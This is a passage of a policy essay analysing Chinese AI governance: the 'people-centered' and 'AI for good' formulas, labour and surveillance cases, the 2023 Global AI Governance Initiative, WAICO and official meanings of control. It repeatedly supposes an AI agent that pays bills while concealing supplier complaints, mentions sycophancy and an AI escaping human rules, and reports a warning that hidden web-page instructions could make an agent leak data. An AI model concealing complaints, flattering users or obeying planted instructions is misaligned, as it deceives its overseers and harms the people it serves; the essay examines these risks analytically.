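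Scholars at the time gave the word *ren* a strongly individual meaning. Xu Chun (2004), a philosopher at Peking University, wanted the phrase to incorporate respect for human dignity, equal human rights and the development of each person's individuality. Yang Jinhai, a senior official at the Party's translation bureau, compared it with Mao's slogan "serve the people" in *Human-oriented and People-oriented* (2008). Yang wrote that "the people" in Mao's slogan was mainly a political concept whose opposite was "the enemy". Hu's phrase went further because it meant that the state should consider the interests of every member of society and protect the rights each person ought to have. Yang also counted the failure to uphold Marxist humanism among the important lessons of socialist history, only 24 years after Hu Qiaomu had rebuked Wang Ruoshui over humanism.

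Xi first proposed "people-centered development" in October 2015, according to *Xictionary* (2024), an explainer in the Tanzanian newspaper The Guardian. *People-centered Development*, an article in a Beijing university journal, gives the usual interpretation that development is for the people, relies on them, and lets them share its results.

The evidence is mixed on whether Xi replaced the individual with the collective. Yang Jinhai had used the same three clauses to explain Hu's phrase, and Hu spoke in 2004 of the "fundamental interests" of the masses. Lü Yaolong and Shi Taiwen (2024) treat the two phrases as stages of one idea that runs through the Party's congress reports. But Xi's wording does make it easier to talk about the people without mentioning any particular person.

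Both phrases appear in AI documents from Xi's time in office.

| Document | Phrase | Whose interests or rights it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, 2021 | *yi ren wei ben* | "human rights" and humanity's fundamental interests; the public interest comes first |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | *yi ren wei ben* | "rights and interests of humanity" |
| "AI Plus" opinions, 2025 | *yi renmin wei zhongxin* | all the people, who share the benefits |
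| AI ethics review measures, 2026 | neither | human well-being; "life and rights" |

The change in the middle of the table is invisible in English because the English versions use "people-centered" for both phrases. The Chinese text of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has Hu's phrase, with *ren*. The Chinese text of the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions (2025) has Xi's phrase, with *renmin*. China does not reserve *ren* for foreign audiences, since the 2021 norms were a domestic document and used it. In a June 2026 essay on AI and Chinese modernization, Lu Weihong and Zhang Tianjing use both phrases without explaining any difference. The choice of phrase is therefore weak evidence of what a document's drafters intended, and the rights the document mentions are a better guide.

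Translation can also obscure which rights are meant. The Initiative's "rights and interests" (*quanyi*) is broader and vaguer than "human rights" (*renquan*), and it assigns them to humanity as a whole, which cannot file a complaint. The wording goes back at least to the Governance Principles that a national expert committee published in 2019. The 2026 measures contain the words *shengming quanli*, which Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translates as respect for "life and rights". The words could equally mean "the right to life", which is much narrower.

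### "Human-centred" at the OECD and in the EU

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the principles, everyone who builds or runs AI should respect the rule of law, human rights, and "democratic and human-centred values", including freedom, dignity, privacy and individual autonomy. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to promote "human-centric" AI and ties the term to the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU, which people can invoke in court.

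In both the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles, the person at the center may need protection from the government. The Act bans some official uses of AI, such as certain forms of social scoring, and restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places. It also lets people complain to a supervisory authority and, for some high-risk systems, gives them a right to an explanation of a decision. These protections have large gaps, since the Act does not cover national security and the OECD's principles are not binding. As a member of the G20, China endorsed "human-centred" AI principles in 2019 that drew on the OECD's.

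Chinese texts mention individual rights, sometimes in strong terms. The 2021 Ethical Norms give people the right to decide whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction or stop an AI system at any time. Article 7 directs those who manage AI to respect privacy, freedom and dignity, and forbids the improper use of power against individuals. But the norms are guidance, and Article 7 does not specify where someone can complain about an official. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* linked the user rights to Beijing's campaign to rein in large technology companies.

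China's binding Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, and refuse a decision made by a machine alone. Chinese citizens can also sue government agencies over particular decisions. But the Party leads both the courts and the agencies, so a plaintiff who challenges something the leadership cares about has no independent body to turn to. China therefore differs from Europe mainly in whom individuals can use their rights against.

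Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) finds the Chinese review criteria broadly similar to those of the OECD and the EU, with more emphasis on control and risk prevention. The procedure, however, differs. The 2026 measures require universities, companies and other institutions doing AI research that raises ethical risks to set up a review committee. An applicant who disagrees with a decision has three working days to appeal to the body that made it. The measures call for channels to report violations, but they give no such appeal to the people an AI system will affect. The article on publicity and education encourages public participation.

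### From the Party to the algorithm

Defenders of the doctrine would reply to this comparison that a state that already represents the people and acts for them does not need to give each person a means of challenging it. Li Mi, who teaches at a school of Marxism in Beijing, applies this idea to AI in *On People's Livelihood Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Li sorts AI's effects on people's livelihood (*minsheng*) into "evils" and "goods" and, like Xiao and Yuan, blames the evils on capitalism. Li believes that a system centered on the people instead of on the growth of capital will resolve the conflict between AI and workers at its root.

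Written out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. All power in China belongs to the people, who share certain fundamental interests.
2. The Party represents those interests and has no separate interests of its own.
3. The Party leads the state, and the state can direct the companies that build and use AI.
4. AI under Party leadership therefore serves the people.

Li Mi quotes Xi for the claim about power and mostly takes the Party's role for granted. Zhou Shi's (2025) account of Xi's people-centered view of innovation includes a "political guarantee," a term that in Party usage normally means the Party's leadership.

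The first step is difficult because people want different things from the same system. A delivery rider wants more time for each trip, while the customer wants hot noodles. *Renmin* also doesn't automatically include everyone. Even under Yang Jinhai's generous definition, which covers each person who takes part in building socialism, someone must decide who does not. Chinese Marxists usually reply that conflicts among the people are not fundamental and that good policy can balance them. Wei Xu (2025) writes in *Value Orientation of Chinese Modernization for an Intelligent Society* that common prosperity does not mean equal wealth or getting rich at the same time. That is sensible, but someone has to set the balance, so the argument depends on the Party's claim to speak for both the rider and the customer.

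The obvious objection to that claim is that Chinese voters cannot replace the Party. Defenders of the claim point to the Party's performance. Zhang Fuwen (2025) calls the people the "final judge" of the Party's work, and surveys suggest that they judge it favorably. Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, in *Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020), report interviews with more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. Satisfaction with the central government rose from 86 to 93 percent over that period. Only about 70 percent were satisfied with their township government in 2016, so people were evidently willing to criticize some officials.

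Fear may still have raised the figure for the central government. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Support for the Party was above 90 percent when the researchers asked directly, and between about 50 and 70 percent when they used the list. That is still high by the standards of many elected governments. But general approval does not show that people agree with a particular use of AI, and people who can never remove the Party from power are in a weak position to judge it.

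The other defense is that the government consults the public. Regulators publish drafts and invite comments, as they did with the AI ethics measures. Lu and Zhang Tianjing describe a channel for residents' opinions in Hangzhou's "City Brain", a system for running the city with data. They say it has improved political participation, but their source is a local newspaper's social media post, and they do not report what residents asked for or how often the city changed its plans. Consultation of this kind can improve a policy but cannot stop one that the leadership has decided on.

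Lu and Zhang Tianjing also quote Xi's 2018 call for AI systems that predict public needs accurately, and they expect such systems to make government more responsive. If a city predicts that old people in one district need a clinic, they may get it sooner. But officials cannot learn from a prediction that the residents object to it, or to the data collection behind it. David Bandurski of China Media Project makes a related criticism of the *People's Daily*'s promises about AI. Residents in the United States, Britain and Germany have organized against AI data centers, and Bandurski doubts that China will see anything similar, because AI's future there is "a promise from on high".

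The third step is more convincing. The Chinese state can change what private companies do, sometimes very quickly. But local officials who want growth may be slow to enforce a rule against a large employer.

The fourth step does not follow even if all the others are true, because a government with the best intentions can still lose control of a machine. Li Mi describes this risk, warning that a superintelligent AI could get around human rules on its own and turn society's wealth to its own purposes. This describes a misaligned agent fairly exactly, and few writers in the schools of Marxism go so far. Yet Li Mi immediately treats this as something that makes capitalist exploitation easier, and later says, without explaining how, that a people-centered system ensures AI remains a "smart server" and does not become people's controller.

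### Delivery riders and the 2022 algorithm rules

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* caused a public outcry when it reported that food-delivery apps kept shortening the time allowed for each trip, and that riders ran red lights to avoid fines for lateness. In practice, "people-centered" should at least mean that software does not pressure workers to ride dangerously.

The state responded in July 2021, when seven agencies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to judge riders and to set moderate targets for orders and punctuality. The rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 went further. According to a 2026 overview by the law firm Han Kun, they cover dispatch and decision-making algorithms as well as news feeds and shopping recommendations. Article 20 requires companies that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, and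 to improve how they assign orders, set hours and impose penalties. After another campaign by regulators in late 2024, Meituan, the largest delivery company, said it would phase out fines for late deliveries and log riders out after 12 hours of work.

The 2026 ethics measures add that reviewers must check for "algorithmic exploitation". Geopolitechs interprets the new system as requiring delivery and ride-hailing platforms to build in a human override. The measures, however, refer to whether "users" can control and intervene in a system. They do not mention delivery platforms or make clear whether the user of a dispatch algorithm is the rider or the company.

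Riders have gained something from this, and the defenders of performance can fairly claim it as a success, since public anger changed policy without an election. But the rules give duties to companies and powers to regulators, and riders have few ways to enforce them on their own. They cannot form an independent union, because the law recognizes only the official federation. Chen Guojiang, a rider in Beijing who organized thousands of colleagues through chat groups and criticized the platforms online, spent most of 2021 in detention on a charge of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". The agencies took up complaints much like Chen's that summer, but the state did not accept that riders might organize to press those complaints themselves.

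### Firing workers to make way for AI

Essays on livelihood predict that AI will destroy some jobs. Lu and Zhang Tianjing quote Xi's instruction to cushion the blow to traditional industries and create new jobs, and warn that the digital divide could become a "livelihood divide". Wei fears that under the logic of capital, AI could become systematic discrimination against living labor and lead to mass unemployment and a humanitarian disaster. Li Mi is less worried, saying the Chinese system has already prepared for the change by reforming the structure of employment. None of the three essays discusses what happens when a company tells a worker that AI has replaced them.

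Arbitrators and judges have had to apply the Labor Contract Law, which lets an employer dismiss someone if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on a new one. Severance is normally a month's pay for each year of service. If the dismissal is unlawful, the employer owes double, so a worker with ten years at a firm gets 20 months' pay instead of ten. The worker can also ask for the job back.

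In December 2025 Beijing's labor authorities published the case of a man named Liu, who had collected map data by hand for a technology company since 2009. The company switched to automated collection with AI, abolished his department and dismissed him, claiming a major change in circumstances. The arbitrators ruled against it. They reasoned that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an outside event like a natural disaster, and that the company could not pass the cost of technical change on to its employee. They said it should have tried to retrain him, reassign him or renegotiate.

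A Hangzhou court reached a similar result in a case it publicized in spring 2026. An employee named Zhou checked the quality of AI models' answers for 25,000 yuan a month. When AI took over the work, the company offered Zhou another post at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused and lost the job, and the court held the dismissal unlawful.

Of the four cases, this one gave individuals the most power. Liu and Zhou each brought a claim, made their employer justify the dismissal, and won. An ordinary 2007 labor statute gave them that power, though the authorities' decision to publicize the rulings fits the people-centered formula. The protection is narrow. It makes dismissal more expensive but does not stop a company from automating, letting fixed-term contracts run out, or hiring fewer graduates. It does little for most delivery riders, because platforms and their contractors rarely treat them as employees.

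### AI companions

Chatbots that act as friends or lovers are a harder case, because users may want what officials consider bad for them. When the industry ministry began a pilot program for ethics reviews in May 2026, Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) listed emotional dependence among the growing risks.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on "human-like" interactive AI, and the final measures followed in 2026. The draft told providers not to design such AI to replace human contact or control users' minds. It required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. If a user spoke clearly of suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.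 Such a rule might have helped Jonathan Gavalas, whose father is suing Google. The draft also banned content that endangers national security.

Bell (2026), a political theorist who works in China, offers a philosophical reason for such rules in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*. He argues that Confucians value warm relations between people, above all in families, and will worry about machines that create an illusion of attachment. He suggests that designers could make robot caregivers ugly instead of cute. In his account, communists mostly ask whether the machine frees people for creative work.

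Suppose an elderly widower wants to talk every evening to a chatbot that imitates his late wife. The draft would have stopped providers from simulating an elderly user's relatives. Officials could say that he is easy to exploit and that a company profits from his grief, and they might well be right. But he is also a *ren* with his own wishes, and the 2021 norms would let him decide which AI services to accept. He could object to the rule by sending a comment during the month of public consultation. The draft also required providers to set up a complaint channel, but this would help him only if a company broke the rule, not if he disagreed with the rule itself. European and American regulators also restrict products for people's own good, but their citizens can more easily challenge a restriction in court or vote against the government that made it.

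### State surveillance

In his 2018 remarks on AI, Xi called for its "in-depth application" in public security and for the protection of "the people's interests and national security". Lu and Zhang Tianjing quote the public security remark as an example of people-centered governance. The ethics measures are similarly ambiguous. They apply to research that may endanger human dignity or public order, among other things. In its introduction to *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the draft, the Georgetown University research center CSET takes this to include protecting the "Communist Party-led social order".

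An individual can win a lawsuit against a company that monitors people. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park in 2019 because it had started requiring face scans from annual pass holders. The courts ordered the park to delete his facial data and, on appeal, his fingerprints. The Personal Information Protection Law later allowed cameras that identify people in public places only if they serve public security and have clear signs.

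Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app used by police in Xinjiang, a region in northwest China, and described it in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app was part of a system that combined data from checkpoints, cameras and home visits to pick out people for investigation. The behavior it treated as suspicious included using too much electricity, avoiding neighbors and leaving home by the back door. Most targets were Uyghurs and other Muslims, and some of the people it flagged ended up in detention camps. The UN's human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions in the region may amount to crimes against humanity.

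Chinese officials reject these findings. They say the measures stopped terrorism that had killed many people, and that the public wants safety most. Xinjiang did suffer deadly attacks before 2017, and protection from them benefits everyone who lives there. But this defense cannot justify a particular arrest unless someone outside the police can examine the evidence. The 2021 norms forbid the improper use of power against individuals, but a Xinjiang resident flagged by the software for a higher electricity bill had no realistic way to find out and no independent court in which to explain the increase.

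## "AI for good" and the Global AI Governance Initiative

The official formula *zhineng xiangshan*, "AI for good", leaves open what is good and who may judge. *Zhineng* means intelligence, or in this context AI, and *xiangshan* means "toward the good". Human Rights Watch and the Chinese officials who defend the police software in Xinjiang would agree that AI should serve good ends, but they disagree on both questions. Officials usually place the phrase next to "people-centered" and sometimes pair it with *xiangshang*, "upward", which becomes "for the positive" in People's Daily's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* (2026).

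### From a company slogan to a diplomatic principle

The older phrase is *keji xiangshan*, "tech for good", and its best-known user is Tencent, the company behind WeChat. Tencent's research institute started a project under that name in 2018, a year after the *People's Daily* had attacked one of the company's games for addicting children. In 2019 Tencent added the phrase to its mission statement.

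The Party and the State Council used *keji xiangshan* in their March 2022 opinions on the ethics of science and technology. That November, a Chinese position paper on AI ethics used *zhineng xiangshan* alongside *yi ren wei ben*, and in October 2023 *zhineng xiangshan* became one of the principles of the Global AI Governance Initiative. The order of events suggests that officials adapted Tencent's slogan, but *xiangshan* ("toward the good") is an ordinary expression in Chinese, so they may have arrived at the wording independently.

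Companies have also borrowed from the state. Yang Qingfeng and Li Kaiyang (2026), philosophers at Fudan University, trace Tencent's newest slogan to the state's 2021 Ethical Norms. The slogan promises AI that will "reassure people and amplify people".

In English, "AI for Good" is also the name of a program run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which has held summits by that name since 2017. The United Nations' *Objective 5.7* lists the 2026 summit among its steps to help developing countries get AI tools and skills. The program brings people together to show what AI can do, whereas the Chinese formula is a principle that China wants governments and developers to adopt.

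In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by China, that contains the phrase "artificial intelligence for good for all". The resolution is easy to confuse with the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative because their aims overlap, but unlike the Initiative, it mentions human rights by name. A government that supported the resolution did not thereby accept the Chinese formula.

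### What counts as good, and who decides

The *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes most fully the benefits officials have in mind. It proposes five campaigns.

- Well-being: telemedicine for remote regions, and good teaching for more children.
- Science: shorter research cycles and work across disciplines.
- Industry: modernized factories, new kinds of business and more jobs.
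- Culture: digital restoration of each country's treasures, and exchange between civilizations.
- Talent: shared courses and exchanges for people who will work with AI.

These are all benefits that AI can bring a country when it works. The introduction has half a sentence on security, and none of the five campaigns deals with a system that fails or resists correction. The list also includes no guidance on choosing between benefits that conflict. A modernized factory may employ fewer people, for example, but "more jobs" appears under the same heading as industrial automation.

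"Good" has a narrower meaning in the 2023 Initiative, where it mostly limits what people may do with AI. They must obey international law, keep AI away from terrorists and criminals, show restraint in military uses, and "align AI development with humanity's common values", namely peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. This last requirement applies to people's own work, so a company could sincerely follow it and still release an agent that hides suppliers' complaints.

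In practice, each government decides what counts as good on its own territory. Suppose a citizen asks a foreign company's chatbot about an opposition party that the government has banned, and local law forbids an honest answer. Such an answer would seem to be good, because democracy and freedom are on the list of common values. But the Initiative also tells suppliers to "strictly abide by" local law. China proposes no court or panel to resolve such a conflict, so local law prevails.

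The best argument for this arrangement is that the alternatives may be worse. If governments do not decide, the decision may fall to a company in California or a ministry in Beijing, and formerly colonized countries have good reason to reject both. A country with few doctors may also reasonably rank telemedicine above goals that matter more to richer countries. But the citizen in the example needs protection from their own government, and sovereignty only protects governments from other governments.

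China hopes for a shared definition of AI for good eventually. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) connects AI for good with bringing countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards closer together, until they gradually form a framework that most countries can accept. Governments would negotiate that framework too.

### How scholars defend the formula

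*The Civilizational Narrative of the Governance Logic of "People-Centered" Promoting "AI for Good"*, in a journal of South China Normal University, defends "AI for good" with historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way people produce things shapes the rest of their history. According to the article, AI both enables people and replaces them, and nobody can judge it by looking at the technology alone. The judgment, it argues, has to start from the needs of "real and historical humans" and consider past, present and possible future technologies.

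This is why no fixed list of good uses would be enough. The same translation program may let a doctor talk to a patient and put an interpreter out of work. All three are real and historical humans, so starting from human needs does not settle how to weigh the gain against the loss.

Yang Qingfeng and Li Kaiyang come closer to offering a test by adopting both halves of Tencent's slogan and attaching conditions to each. They argue that people can feel reassured about a system if they can understand the reasons for its decisions, object to them or stop the system, and trace who is responsible when it does harm. Yang and Li want people to keep these powers in medical diagnosis and in AI advice on criminal sentences, however much time the machine saves. The sentencing example matters because judges work for the state, while most writers in the schools of Marxism criticize only companies.

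Yang and Li hold that a system amplifies people only if they can still solve the same kind of problem after it is taken away. A chatbot would fail this test if a student wrote better essays with it and worse ones without it. Yang and Li also mention sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false beliefs. It leaves users satisfied but no better informed, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a system does good. Researchers could run both checks on real products, which makes the checks considerably more concrete than the phrase "toward the good".

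Yang and Li add a practical reason to Yang's earlier case against the tool view. An agent may change its route mid-task and set its own sub-goals, so people who think of it as a tool will give it the wrong permissions and blame the wrong party when something goes wrong. They also treat value alignment as a continuing negotiation that developers cannot finish during training. The official formula can therefore accommodate a misaligned agent, at least as these two philosophers interpret it. However, their safeguards depend on people noticing that something is wrong, and an accountant with the right to stop the bill-paying agent will not do so while the number of complaints looks reassuringly low.

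The booklet is more critical when it discusses power. It borrows the historian Lewis Mumford's idea of the "megamachine", a system in which a single center commands a mass of replaceable people. It warns that a superintelligence could become the ultimate megamachine, and that ethical appeals alone will not spread the benefits fairly where a monopoly controls the computing power. That point is awkward for a slogan that began in a very large company. Tencent's research institute was the invited partner for the booklet, whose disclaimer states that the views are the writers' own.

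### The eleven provisions of 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road program of Chinese-backed infrastructure. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 11 provisions and a short introduction that repeats the Party's principle of equal emphasis on development and security.

The table sorts the provisions by what each is mainly meant to regulate. "States" covers relations between countries, "users" covers what people and organizations that build or use AI may do with it, and "systems" covers the properties and behavior of the AI.

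| | Content of the provision | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose: human well-being, sustainable development, action on climate | Users |
| 2 | Sovereignty: obey other countries' laws; no disinformation or interference | States |
| 3 | AI for good: common values, no terrorist or criminal use, military restraint | Users |
| 4 | Equal rights to develop AI, open-source sharing, no exclusive groups or supply barriers | States |
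| 5 | Testing by risk level, explainability, human control, traceability | Systems |
| 6 | Privacy and data security | Users |
| 7 | Fairness and non-discrimination | Users |
| 8 | Ethics first: guidelines, reviews, accountability | Users |
| 9 | Wide participation, consensus, respect for different national policies | States |
| 10 | Technology for governing AI, including AI that prevents AI risks | Systems |
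| 11 | A voice and aid for developing countries; talks at the UN on an institution to govern AI | States |

Of the 11 provisions, five are mainly about users, four about states and two about AI systems themselves. Those two take up about 95 of the roughly 700 words in the English version, or 14 percent. Some of the classifications are debatable. The provision on discrimination could count as a third about systems, because a program can pick up a bias from its training data without anyone intending it. A strict reader might exclude the provision on governance technology, because it does not specify which risks it covers. Depending on these choices, only one to three of the provisions are about systems.

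The longest provision is against exclusive groups. In it, China objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The provision names no country, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and had tightened the rules the day before Xi's announcement. The text must have been ready by then, so China was responding to the earlier restrictions.

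The purpose provision makes "social security" a condition of AI development. The English wording can mislead, because the Chinese words mean public safety, not pensions. A government could therefore cite the same sentence to support both a hospital system and a network of police cameras.

The provision on testing does the most to address misaligned agents. It calls for more careful management of riskier AI but doesn't define risk levels or specify the tests or who would run them. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably look harmless if the risk level depends on what a system is for, but it might get much closer scrutiny if the level depends on what the system can do, because it has access to the company's money and messages.

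Under the same provision, developers are to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", whatever the risk level. This is the only part of the Initiative that plainly applies to a system that escapes its operators. It imposes a strong duty but gives no instructions for developers who cannot fulfil it, such as whether to keep the system off the market.

The count does not show that the drafters thought AI could not escape control, since governments write diplomatic texts for other governments and naturally fill them with sovereignty and trade. Two weeks later, though, China joined the United States, Britain and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". China was thus willing to sign a diplomatic text that mentioned the problem explicitly, but gave more space to access and sovereignty in its own.

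China has not replaced the Initiative. The Government of China's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025) presented it again to a UN commission more than two years after Xi announced it.

### From training courses to an international organization

The later plans mostly develop the provision on developing countries. The July 2024 UN resolution was about capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, equipment, data and rules that a country needs to use AI. The AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024) reports that more than 140 countries joined China in backing the resolution. The United States also supported it. The resolution leaves out military AI, on which the 2023 Initiative had asked for restraint.

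That September, China and Zambia hosted a meeting at the UN for representatives of more than 80 countries and international organizations, according to Geopolitechs. Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced a capacity-building plan there "for good and for all", which the Foreign Ministry says contains five visions and ten actions.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is broader than the 2023 initiative, but its safety measures are more specific. The first of its 13 points is about the opportunities of AI, and later ones cover industry, infrastructure, data and energy before safety comes up in point 10. There, China proposes that countries share information about threats, prepare emergency responses and spend more on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. Another point suggests that countries recognize each other's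 safety assessments. If an evaluator in one country caught the bill-paying agent hiding complaints, countries could use such arrangements to warn everyone else who used it.

The Action Plan omits the 2023 requirement that AI always remain under human control and refers more generally to "safety and controllability". It recommends traceability to prevent people from misusing AI. Two months later, the AI+ initiative contained even less about safety. The documents did not place steadily more emphasis on risks from AI systems themselves between 2023 and 2025, although Xi again demanded that AI stay under human control in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai.

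The most ambitious step is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Laos and Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the agreement commits the organization to the people-centered principle and to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A domestic formula had thus become treaty language within 15 months of Xi's April 2025 remarks to the Party's top leaders.

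The first signatories also included Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries, as Vaid (2026) reports in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. By mid-August there were 38 signatories. The United States is not a member.

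According to RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, the organization is meant mainly to harmonize technical standards, make different countries' systems work together, and support open-source software. It also broadly aims to promote safe and trustworthy AI, but testing models is not among its main functions. Ma had described it in 2025 as a platform for "connecting supply with demand", which suggests a focus on trade more than inspection.

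It will have a secretariat and a council of all the members. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that two-thirds of the members must be present for a decision. They must first seek consensus, but if they can't reach it, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories become full members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could then carry a decision, so on paper the other members could outvote China.

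All this is still a plan, so nobody can yet judge the organization by its results. China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, 2026, and three days later Xinhua quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesperson as saying that China was the first country to ratify it. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* noted after the signing that the members had not yet settled who would lead the organization.

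### Help for excluded countries or a weapon against Washington?

China presents these plans as help for countries that richer ones have left out, and the exclusion is real. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international agreements and statements on AI governance, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had taken part in none of them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed this problem at the Shanghai conference, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

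Poorer countries also have reason to worry about their supply of chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule limiting sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, but governments planning data centers had seen how quickly Washington could restrict their access to chips.

China has made some concrete offers. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centers with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Spread evenly over some 130 developing countries, the training places amount to fewer than eight per country each year, which is useful for a small ministry but will hardly close the gap. China's open-source models probably matter more. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that users in developing countries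 find Chinese models attractive and often cheaper than American ones, which are mostly closed.

Evidence of rivalry is just as easy to find, and much of it comes from China. Global Times' *China announces AI capacity-building action plan* (2024) reported that when Wang Yi announced the plan, he said AI should not be a tool for maintaining hegemony, which is the usual Chinese charge against the United States. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on a state-run website, opens with the "structural balance of global power". Ma hoped that WAICO would use Shanghai's "first mover advantage". If Chinese engineers help write the standards that 38 countries adopt, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell in those countries.

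The consultant George Chen told Ng and Chan that WAICO can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains with countries such as Japan, Britain and India. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. If they send it, they will be doing roughly what the Initiative accuses unnamed countries of doing, which would help China's case whatever its own motives.

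The two readings are compatible, because AI that China offers in order to compete with a rival can still be useful to the countries that receive it. Those countries are likely to care more about the price, and whether they can switch to another supplier, than about China's motives. China's offers differ a good deal in how easy it is to switch. A government that downloads an open-source model can keep running it on its own computers even if it falls out with Beijing. Switching is much harder for a government that builds its hospitals around a Chinese company's online service and adopts technical standards that only Chinese products meet.

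How China distributes its help would be better evidence of its motives. If China chooses the 30 countries that get the weather warnings by need, they should include some that stayed out of WAICO or joined Pax Silica. Giving the warnings only to its supporters would strongly support the rivalry reading. Neither the *People's Daily* nor Ng and Chan report how China will choose.

For misaligned AI, the rivalry between China and the United States matters more than the motives. The 2025 Action Plan asks countries to share information about AI threats, which is hardest between rivals. Suppose a ministry in Tanzania discovers that an AI agent from a Chinese company has been concealing complaints. It could report this to an organization in Shanghai, but China, the host, has an interest in selling Chinese AI. If the agent were American, the regulators who most need the warning would be in the United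 States, which does not belong to the organization. China and the United States agreed to hold direct talks on AI after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The two governments could share such a warning there, but Tanzania would not take part.

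## "Secure and controllable": what official texts mean by control and loss of control

To warn each other about an AI system that is out of control, China and the United States need to mean roughly the same thing by "control". Chinese officials who call for "secure and controllable" AI (*anquan kekong*) may mean any of four things. One is that people can correct or stop a machine. The other three, which Arcesati mentions in the DigiChina forum on Xi's Shanghai speech, are political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Officials use the word for loss of control, *shikong*, almost as loosely.

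### Four things an official may want to control

Political control concerns what AI systems write. Sheehan and Singer (2025) find in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. In September 2024 the national standards committee for cybersecurity (TC260) warned in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) that AI-generated content can threaten "ideological security". A year later the second version of the framework recommended filters on a model's inputs and outputs, partly to ensure the "controllability" of generated content. Controllability in this sense depends only on whether a chatbot avoids prohibited content, such as discussion of a banned party.

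Control can also mean keeping attackers out. The 2024 framework warns that self-driving cars, medical systems and the like may suffer "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks". Here the owner loses control, and somebody else may gain it. According to issue #26 of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, similarly warned in March 2026 that hidden instructions in a web page could make the AI agent OpenClaw leak data. CNCERT also listed the danger of agents misreading what their users want, which can happen without any attacker.

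Official texts use a separate phrase for independence from foreign suppliers, *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable". Xi used it at the Politburo session of April 2025, when he called for Chinese AI hardware and software that no other country could cut off. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) required a security assessment of the supply chain behind a model, a requirement missing from the October 2023 draft. The 2024 framework accuses "certain countries" of maliciously disrupting that supply chain with export restrictions.

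Human command over an AI system is the meaning of "control" closest to the one safety researchers use. Under the 2024 framework, government departments and operators of critical infrastructure should ensure that AI products work "under human authorization and remain subject to human control", and should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

These aims often support each other. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. But achieving three of them doesn't guarantee the fourth. The agent that pays suppliers' bills could run on Chinese chips, withstand every hacking attempt, never write about politics, and still move complaints to a folder nobody reads.

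### Watching for danger while development continues

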